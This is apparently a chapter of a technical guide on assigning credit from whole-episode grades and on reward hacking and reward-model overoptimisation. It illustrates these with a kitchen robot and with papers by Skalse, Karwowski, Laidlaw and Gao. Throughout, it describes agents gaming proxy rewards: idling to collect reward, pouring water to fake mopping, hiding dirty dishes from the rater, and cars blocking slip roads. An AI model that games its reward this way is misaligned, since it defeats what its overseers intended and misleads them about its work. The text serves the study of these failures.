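The simplest approach gives every action in an episode the same credit. If the episode scored above average, the algorithm makes all its actions more probable, and if it scored below average, less probable. A useless action occurs in good episodes about as often as in bad ones, so over many episodes the increases and decreases in its probability mostly cancel. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calls this approach "the workhorse" for agents that take many steps. But it makes poor use of each episode. Savani, Kveton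 and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, point out that equal credit reinforces the poor steps of a successful episode along with the good ones. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor note in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length if good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

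The alternative is to estimate a separate reward for each step. Most methods that do this assume the score is the sum of the step rewards, plus noise.

### Three steps and one score

Suppose the robot washes a plate, wipes the counter and sweeps the floor, and the rater gives this three-step run a 4. If the rewards for the steps are w, p and s, the grade shows only that w + p + s = 4. Rewards of 4, 0 and 0 fit this, and so do 0, 1 and 3. Runs with a different mix of steps narrow the choice:

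| Steps in the run | Score | What the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Wash, wipe, sweep | 4 | w + p + s = 4 |
| Wash, wash, wipe | 5 | 2w + p = 5 |
| Wipe, wipe, sweep | 3 | 2p + s = 3 |

Only w = 2, p = 1 and s = 1 satisfies all three equations. A thousand more copies of the first run would average out the noise in its total but would not show how that total is divided.

If the robot always wipes the counter after washing a plate, the scores determine only the sum of the two actions' rewards, w + p, and the reward model may credit all 3 points to wiping. This does no harm while the two actions occur together. But training can lead the robot to do one without the other, and if it wipes three times and washes nothing, it gets a predicted score of 9.

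### Least squares on whole-episode scores

Efroni and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each episode, the agent stores the score V and a list d of how often it took each action in each state. The estimated rewards r are the ones that minimise

Σ (d·r − V)² + λ Σ r²

The first sum runs over all episodes so far, and d·r is the predicted score. The constant λ keeps the estimates small where the data do not determine them. With only the first run in the table and λ = 1, the method gives each of the three steps a reward of 1. The split is even because a single run provides no evidence for any other division.

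The agent also has to produce episodes that supply such evidence. One version of the algorithm adds a bonus to a policy's predicted return if earlier episodes covered its steps poorly. Finding the best policy by this rule takes too much computation, so a more practical version draws a random reward function from those that fit the data reasonably well, then follows the best policy for it.

Efroni and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's expected returns fall short of the best policy's. They prove that, with high probability, regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore falls to about a tenth when the agent has a hundred times as many episodes.

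The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, episodes of equal length, and a record of the agent's steps. Each step's reward must have a fixed average that depends only on the state and action, and the score must be the actual sum of the rewards. A five-point grade fails the last requirement even if the rater is careful, because it is rounded and has a ceiling.

The regret bound also depends on the number of states. When the agent must also learn how its environment works, the bound grows with the square of that number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, reduced this to the square root, which is close to the best possible once the number of episodes is large. Even the improved bound is little help for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice and so has an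 enormous number of states. The learner also needs a record of the steps in each episode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, cite a result that if the learner sees only the totals, worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### One good-or-bad label per episode

A rater may say only whether a run was good or bad. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the probability of the label "good" is

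1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ))

where φ is a list of features of the whole run and w contains their unknown weights. A feature can count steps, as in the least-squares method, but it can also describe the run as a whole, such as whether the sink was empty at the end. The label therefore need not come from a sum of step rewards. The algorithm fits the weights by logistic regression. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted chance of success, after adding bonuses for runs unlike the labelled ones and for actions whose consequences it has rarely seen.

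Regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the logistic formula is correct, that the learner knows the features in advance, and that the features and weights stay within known limits. It again assumes finitely many states and actions.

Maximising the chance of a "good" label is different from maximising a sum, even when the features add up over the steps. Suppose the robot has one action left. A safe action adds 1 to w·φ, while a risky one adds 4 or subtracts 2 with equal probability, so both add 1 on average.

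| Total before the last action | Chance of "good" after the safe action | Chance of "good" after the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 37% |
| +3 | 98% | 87% |

The robot should take risks after a bad start and be cautious after a good one, even if the kitchen looks the same in both cases. Its best policy depends on the history of the run as well as the current state.

Because of this, searching for a policy takes a lot of computation. With only 10 states and 4 actions, there are about 10³² possible records of 20 steps. Chatterji and colleagues do not guarantee that their main algorithm can finish this search in a reasonable time. They also give an efficient version, but its regret grows faster than the main algorithm's. It also needs features that add up over the steps and an environment that the agent can explore thoroughly.

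### Scoring parts of an episode

Raters could also score several shorter segments of each run. For language models, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* fits a reward model to short, complete stretches of text instead of whole responses or single tokens.

Whether segments speed up learning depends on the kind of feedback, according to Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments. With a good-or-bad label for each segment, their regret bound contains the factor

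exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible size of a step reward. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, this factor is about 72 billion with one segment, 148 with five and 3.5 with twenty. Du and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size.

This is because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. If two runs have true returns of 10 and 8, a rater who follows the formula calls them good 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so the labels hardly ever distinguish them. If each run is split into ten segments with equal returns, the segments have returns of 1 and 0.8. The rater calls these good 73% and 69% of the time, a difference that a moderate number of labels can reveal.

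If the rater instead reports the sum of the rewards in each segment, extra segments barely help. The learner gets more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when the aim is to estimate the return of a whole episode. In simulations with 100-step episodes, regret fell rapidly with more segments under good-or-bad labels and stayed almost level under sums. Both environments were very small, with nine states in the simulation using labels and three in the one using sums.

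Liu and colleagues found the same contrast when rewards depend on a limited number of known features, a setting that allows a very large number of states. They also let the learner choose where to divide each episode and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee.

The result for sums assumes that every step adds its own independent error, so a score for a short segment contains less noise than a score for a whole run. But a person may be wrong by about one grade however long the clip is. In that case, adding up ten segment scores gives a noisier estimate of the total than scoring the run once. A five-point grade falls somewhere between a label and a sum, so segments should help most when whole runs nearly all receive the same grade.

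### How adding up rewards can teach a robot to linger

All these guarantees assume that every episode has the same length, but the kitchen robot decides when to return to its dock. Adding up step rewards can then create the wrong objective, because the robot can raise its total by putting off finishing. Suppose a rater gives a 20-step run a 3 and the reward model gives each step 0.15. If the model also gives 0.15 to a step in which the robot stands still, 20 idle steps after the work raise the predicted return to 6, above the highest grade a rater can give.

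Grading some runs that contain idle time helps. If a 40-step run with 20 idle steps also gets a 3, fitting lowers the reward for idling towards zero. But a scale that starts at 1 works against this. If the robot stands still for a whole 20-step run, the rater has to give at least a 1. That is 0.05 per idle step, which adds up to 5 over 100 idle steps.

Numbering the grades from 0 to 4 removes this credit. Numbering them from −2 to 2 would give each step of a poor run a negative reward, so a clumsy robot would earn the most by stopping at once. Adding a constant to every grade can therefore change which behaviour earns the most reward when episodes vary in length and the reward model spreads the grades over the steps.

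#### Positive reward cycles

The same problem appeared when researchers treated live human feedback as reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents with TAMER. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. With feedback this positive, an agent can often find a rewarding loop like the one in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, repeating the loop forever is worth more than reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

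They tested it on a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of 19 trainers and trained an agent on each model. Without discounting, all 19 agents had the worst possible performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, only one of them avoided this. The agents that failed generally collected more predicted human reward than those that succeeded.

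These trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate feedback, so they had no reason to avoid rewarding loops. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent in a small maze. The agent used one of five discount factors, and the trainers could adapt to its behaviour. Success still fell as the agent gave more weight to the future, and 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one rewarding loop.

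If a reward model divides the score for a whole run into a positive reward for each step, the robot can collect more reward by repeating steps. The score for the whole run doesn't create this loop by itself.

#### Remedies

A discount factor of 0.99 does little to discourage lingering, because 0.15 per step forever is still worth 0.15/0.01 = 15. Much heavier discounting worked in Knox and Stone's maze, where agents that considered only the immediate reward did best. But such an agent learns which action to take in each place without learning the goal of the task. Heavy discounting also suits feedback on single actions better than scores for whole episodes, where an early action may matter only because of what it leads to.

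Knox and Stone considered other remedies in a longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They rejected making all rewards negative because this treats every ending as a goal, including failures. They mentioned giving a positive reward for finishing but did not test it directly. They did test removing the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it went straight back to the start and kept earning reward, so it lost no reward by finishing.

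With this change, agents that looked far ahead did as well as short-sighted ones and learned more about the task. Of the 19 agents successfully trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test positions off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, nine of the 19 found another way, while none of the agents with a factor below 0.9 did.

The remedy worked less well when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as it would have to in a large environment. This agent took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for an agent that updated every position. Knox and Stone suspect that positive feedback made familiar places look better than places the agent had never visited, whose estimated value was still zero.

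For graded runs, removing the end of the episode would also change the objective. A robot that starts on another kitchen as soon as it finishes one does best by maximising reward per step. Earning a 3 in 20 steps (0.15 per step) then beats earning a 5 in 40 steps (0.125 per step), so the robot learns to do quick, mediocre work.

*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages the scores of the steps instead of adding them, so a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. But extra easy steps can still raise the average. If three steps score 1, 1 and 0.4, their average is 0.8, and two more easy steps that score 1 raise it to 0.88. Giving the robot its whole predicted grade once, at the end, avoids both problems but brings back the original difficulty of working out which steps contributed to the grade.

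### Scores that are not sums

Raters may not score an episode by adding up its steps. Lee and colleagues' rubric, for example, covers only the final state. Psychologists also describe a "peak–end rule", by which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to its length. That research is mainly about people's own experiences, such as pain, so it is only indirect evidence about how someone grades a robot.

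Dividing a score among steps can go wrong when the rater judges a run by its worst moment. Suppose the robot carries three plates in each run, and the rater gives a 5 if no plates break and a 2 if any do. The table shows the sum that best fits the scores of one run of each kind.

| Plates broken | Rater's grade | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 |

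The rater takes off 3 points for the first broken plate, but the reward model takes off only 0.9. An agent trained on this model will accept a broken plate if that raises the rest of its predicted score by more than 0.9. More grades of the same kinds of run would not correct this, because no sum of per-step rewards can reproduce the rater's rule.

The order of events causes a similar difficulty. Mopping a floor before sweeping it gives a worse result than sweeping first, even though the actions are the same. Developers can sometimes solve this by adding memory to the state. If the state includes whether the floor has been swept, the reward model can give mopping a different reward in each case. Likewise, if it includes whether a plate has already broken, the model can subtract 3 points for the first break and nothing for later ones. To choose what to add, the developers have to know in advance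 what the rater's grade depends on.

A reward model that takes the whole run as input does not need such a list, but it has other drawbacks. It allows an action to be worth different amounts in different runs, so it will usually need more graded runs. The policy may need to depend on the whole run so far, which leads to the computationally demanding search in Chatterji and colleagues' method. And because the model gives one number per run, developers still have to divide that number among the steps.

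#### Crediting changes in the whole score

*Turns Matter* (2026) offers an exact way to divide a score even if it is not a sum. The method trains a model that watches a video and decides at each moment whether to speak. Let U₀ be the score if the model stays silent throughout, and Uₜ the score if it keeps its first t actions and then stays silent. The credit for step t is

rₜ = Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁

These credits add up to the final score minus U₀, because the scores in between cancel. Suppose the robot carries the first plate safely and breaks the other two. For the rater who judges by the worst moment, the scores are 5 at the start and 5, 2 and 2 after the first, second and third plates, so the credits are 0, −3 and 0.

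Savani and colleagues use a similar method for models that turn random noise into an image over many steps. They estimate the finished image from each partly finished one, score that estimate, and credit each step by how much it raised the score. Training was faster and reached a higher final reward than when every step got equal credit.

Crediting each step with only the immediate change in score can penalise a useful step that temporarily makes things worse. Suppose emptying a cupboard lowers the kitchen's score from 3 to 2, and cleaning and refilling it raises the score to 5. Emptying the cupboard would get a credit of −1. *Turns Matter* avoids this by crediting each decision with the total change in score from that point on, so emptying the cupboard gets 5 − 3 = 2.

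For a 20-step run, this method needs 21 scores. A person is unlikely to provide that many, so a reward model has to score unfinished runs. If its training data consist mainly of finished kitchens, its errors on half-finished ones could give individual steps too much or too little credit. The credits would still add up to the right total, because these errors cancel in the sum.

#### Judging the steps themselves

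Some recent methods for language-model agents ask an automatic grader about the steps directly. *DRACO* (2026) has a grader check a run against a rubric and identify the steps responsible for each criterion that the run passed or failed. *DRACO* then uses these results to divide the run's single training signal among its steps, keeping the total the same. Steps that the grader doesn't link to any criterion get the average quality of those it does.

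*TrajEvolve* (2026) labels each step as necessary or redundant by checking afterwards whether the task needed it. It does not try to measure how much each step contributed, because the true amount is "practically unobtainable". The labels should work well against lingering, since idle steps are redundant. They suit pass-or-fail tasks better than graded ones. If leaving out a step would lower a run's grade from 5 to 4, neither label describes the step properly.

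## Why can a reward model that predicts scores well still produce the wrong behaviour?

Training an agent on a reward model can go wrong even when the raters are consistent, the scale is fine enough, and the model predicts held-out scores almost perfectly. Prediction error is an average over the episodes people scored, whereas training pushes the agent towards the episodes the model rates highest.

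Suppose the kitchen robot can produce 1,000 kinds of episode, all equally common at first, and 200 kinds deserve each grade from 1 to 5. The reward model grades 999 kinds exactly right but gives 5.2 to the remaining kind, which deserves a 1. The mean error is 4.2/1,000 = 0.0042 grades, about a hundredth of the error that Leng and colleagues report for their robot reward model. The correlation between the outputs and the deserved grades is 0.996. A test on 100 random episodes would miss the bad kind about 90% of the time. Yet an agent that maximises the output produces the bad kind every time, because no other kind gets more than 5.

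A KL penalty of strength β makes this less extreme. With the same reward model, the bad kind makes up 3.6% of the ideal policy's episodes when β = 0.1 and 99% when β = 0.02.

A reward model can overrate an episode for several reasons, which differ in how much harm they do and whether more human scores would help.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

Even if a model's errors are zero on average, the run with the highest output is likely to be one that the model overrates. The size of this effect is easy to derive if quality and error both follow normal distributions. Let q be the quality of a run, with mean m and standard deviation σ_q. The model's output is y = q + e, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation σ_e and is independent of q. Given an output y, the probability density of q is proportional to

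exp(−(q − m)²/2σ_q²) × exp(−(y − q)²/2σ_e²)

The first factor reflects how common runs of quality q are, and the second how probable an error of y − q is. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, (q − m)/σ_q² = (y − q)/σ_e², which gives

expected quality = m + k(y − m), where k = σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The expected quality is the output shrunk towards the mean. With m = 3, σ_q = 0.4 and σ_e = 0.3, k is 0.64, so a run with an output of 4.5 has an expected quality of 3.96. The table shows the average result of picking the run with the highest output.

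| Runs to choose from | Output of the chosen run | Quality of the chosen run | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.25 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.62 | 4.04 | 0.58 |

The more runs there are to choose from, the more the reward model's output overstates the chosen run's quality. But under these assumptions the quality itself still rises, so choosing from more runs never makes the robot worse.

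Choosing from more runs can lead to a worse choice if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose a camera fault adds 4 points to the reward model's output for one run in every 1,000, whatever the run's quality. If the run with the highest output is chosen from 100 runs, its average quality is about 3.7. With 10,000 runs, about ten have the fault and one of them almost certainly has the highest output, so the average quality of the chosen run falls to about 3.5.

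*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast for training with a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed (large ones are very rare), weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

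Experiments on language models also give the normal model some support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed rewards. The formula they derived from this fitted their results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

### Errors that do not average out

If a fitted model gives a run the wrong output, it gives the same wrong output each time, and similar runs often get similar errors. A policy can therefore learn to exploit these errors, as with the hedging words in the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues. Three kinds of learnable error matter for the robot.

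Training can take the robot outside the range of episodes that people scored. Suppose the scored episodes include between 0 and 4 minutes of scrubbing a non-stick pan, and each minute raises the score by half a point, from 2 to 4. A reward model that has learned this straight line predicts every one of those scores exactly. It also predicts a score of 12 for an episode with 20 minutes of scrubbing, which ruins the coating. A neural network need not extend the line like this, but no human score constrains its predictions beyond 4 minutes. Held-back scores won't reveal the error because they cover the same range, but scoring some of the new episodes would.

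The model may also reward a feature that correlated with high grades but did not cause them. Suppose that in 48 of 100 graded runs the robot mopped the floor, leaving it wet, and the rater gave a 5. In two more runs a leak wet the floor, and the rater gave a 1. In the other 50 the floor stayed dry, and the rater gave a 2. If the model uses only wetness to predict the grade, its best prediction for a wet floor is 4.84, and its average error over all 100 runs is only 0.15 of a grade. Pouring water on the floor is quicker than mopping it, so training favours pouring. Only two of the 100 runs showed that a wet floor could get a low grade, and another thousand runs in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 4.84. The developers would need a model that can recognise mopping, and enough runs in which the floor is wet for some other reason.

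A reward model can predict a rater's scores without error and still reward the wrong behaviour if the rater never saw a relevant feature, such as dirty dishes hidden in a cupboard. Predicting this rater's scores more accurately would only increase the reward for hiding dishes.

### Unhackable reward functions

Researchers have tried to state exactly when a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the intended objective, is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two functions are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

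J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. Ties don't count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is really better.

The paper's example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them.

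Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy gives the first policy a higher value than the second (0.9 against 0.5), although its true value is lower (0.9 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that any two unhackable reward functions rank all the policies in a set identically if the set is rich enough. The set must contain an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies reachable by small changes to its action probabilities. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It excludes *trivial* reward functions, which give every policy the same value.

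A policy's value is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, the average number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The weights are the rewards. If two such sums have different relative weights, some change in the counts will raise one and lower the other. Suppose a minute of washing dishes is worth 1.1 and a minute of polishing is worth 1, but the reward model gives 1 to each. Replacing 20 minutes of washing with 21 minutes of polishing raises the model's total from 20 to 21 but lowers the intended total from 22 to 21.

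Looking only at good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem still applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this second result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, and also derives the main theorem from a more general theory. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, fitting a model to grades may not find it.

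Grades provide much less information than the theorem requires. The ranking method R4 accepts any reward function that puts the graded episodes in the right order, but an unhackable model must also rank averages over episodes correctly. The two functions in the earlier R4 example both fit the grades perfectly, but they disagree about a steady and an erratic policy, so they are a hackable pair.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, at least in the settings it covers, but the conclusion about safety is too strong, because hackability is defined without regard to how large a loss is or whether training would ever lead to it. In the polishing example, the loss is less than 5%. The definition also counts excellent policies with a low proxy reward, which training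 on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

### How training can turn from helpful to harmful

A hackable proxy often works well at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why. It uses a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

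Each policy's visit counts can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and corners, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's value is how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between two directions, measured within the space the polytope occupies, shows how much the two reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, the reward functions rank every policy the same way.

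If training starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest route up the proxy, the true value rises at first, provided the angle is less than 90 degrees. When the route hits a face, it has to turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true value.

For example, suppose a robot has 30 minutes to divide among washing dishes, polishing and standing idle. A minute of washing is really worth 2, a minute of polishing 1 and a minute of idling 0, but the reward model swaps the values for washing and polishing. The angle between the true reward and the model's reward is 60 degrees.

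| Stage | Washing | Polishing | Idle | Value under the model | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | 20 | 25 |
| No idle time left | 10 min | 20 min | 0 min | 50 | 40 |
| End of training | 0 min | 30 min | 0 min | 60 | 30 |

At first the robot replaces idle time with polishing, which raises both the model's value and the intended value. Once it has no idle time left, it can polish more only by washing less. The model's value then keeps rising, while the intended value falls from 40 to 30.

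Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, on the steepest route, each stretch gains less proxy reward per unit of movement than the one before. In the example, the model's value rises by 2 for each minute reassigned in the first stretch and by 1 in the second. The route therefore turns further from the proxy's direction with each stretch, which makes a drop in true value more likely as training continues. A drop is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

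To measure how often such drops occur, the researchers generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. They paired a random true reward with proxies at varying distances from it and gradually increased the strength of optimisation. The true value fell below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops can therefore occur without a specially constructed example, though optimising a wrong reward often doesn't cause one. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for robots trained on human grades. Errors in a fitted reward model have patterns, such as the wet floor, that random rewards lack.

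The explanation has other limits. It assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route, but a neural network's updates may not. It requires rewards for single steps, so it doesn't directly cover a rater who judges a run by its worst moment. Nobody can calculate the angle exactly without knowing the intended objective, but experts could estimate it, and developers can use such an estimate to decide when to stop training.

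### Proxies that are accurate at the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it seems right for the behaviour they have in mind. Their definition has two parts:

1. A reward function is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a chosen *base policy* visits. This is usually the policy from which training starts.
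2. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

The first part of the definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second part sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre policy does not count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

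Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, so traffic already on it moved freely while the drivers behind the blockade waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

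The same pattern appeared in four other environments, including insulin dosing and the training of a language model. All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising each one without restriction produced a policy worse than the base. Several of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, so the experiments confirm that the definition fits familiar cases, but they do not measure how often correlated proxies fail.

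The definition applies directly to graded scores. If a reward model predicts well on new runs of the policy that produced its training data, it should be a correlated proxy. Hacking can still occur because those good predictions cover only the runs that policy tends to produce.

A theorem in the same paper puts a limit on the damage. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. Then

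(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

The robot with 1,000 kinds of episode shows how much the last term matters. If each kind counts as a single action, r is 0.996. A policy that chooses equally among the 201 kinds with the highest outputs has a χ² of about 4. The theorem guarantees that it improves on the base policy by at least 1.74 grades, and the actual improvement is 1.98. A policy that always produces the bad kind has a χ² of 999. The theorem guarantees only that the average falls by no more than 2.004 grades, and the actual fall is 2. Even a correlation of 0.996 gives almost no protection when a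 policy has moved this far from the base policy. The result supports penalising such movement, a remedy that later work examines.

The guarantee has conditions that are hard to check. Calculating the bound requires r, which can't be calculated without knowing the true reward. The bound also doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does, and it can be negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the raters all overlook the same thing, a model's predictions may correlate closely with their scores but poorly with the intended objective.

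The threshold also means that whether a case counts as reward hacking depends on where training starts. In the example with 30 minutes, the intended value rises from 25 to 40 and then falls to 30. This does not count as reward hacking, because the final policy is still better than the first. If the robot had started with 20 minutes of washing and 5 of polishing, the intended value would have started at 45 and ended at the same 30, which does count. A robot that starts out incompetent could therefore lose much of what it gained in training without meeting the definition.

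### Worst cases and typical cases

Theorems about misspecified rewards often describe the worst case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about. The usual worry is an agent that pursues a somewhat different goal and does harm as a side effect. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which makes the animals suffer, but much less than if people had set out to torture them.

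The same researchers also proved a result about average outcomes, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). It concerns an agent that knows its environment well and fully maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. Such an agent performs acceptably on average only if the proxy contains enough information about the designers' wishes:

bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5, maximising an unrelated reward achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. A five-point grade carries at most 2.3 bits, so the designers would need about a million grades,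 even if no grade repeated information from the others.

This is more informative than a worst case, but it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. A grade for one clean kitchen would then not help predict the grade for the next, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem covers perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so grouping them does not make any group much easier to reach. That is plausible for their main example, software that runs an electricity grid, but less convincing for a kitchen, where a few thousand varied grades may cover most of what the robot can do.

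## How does the gap change as optimisation gets stronger?

The robot that replaced first idle time and then washing with polishing shows that the intended value can rise and then fall during training. But it doesn't show how soon the value starts to fall, or how far, when developers fit a reward model to real data. To measure that, researchers have to check the agent against the intended objective at many stages of training, and paying people for each check is expensive.

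### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting one reward model stand in for the people. Their language models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series and are small and old by present standards, but later researchers have reused the design. It had four steps:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward.
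2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, to up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and recorded both scores along the way.

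They optimised in two ways, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This leaves the language model unchanged but shifts the distribution of the final answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

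Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
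|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 15.1 | 0.86 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which here means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to its starting value at a KL divergence of 25. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not see the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

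Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold reward also began to decline at a higher KL divergence. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods, and a KL limit that suits one may be wrong for the other. Plotting the gold reward against the proxy's score instead made the two methods look much more alike.

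### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. With the language model and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the proxy's number of parameters grew.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once changed nothing, so the small data sets lacked information rather than training time.

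A larger language model gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy faster. This is weak evidence about much larger models, because the researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

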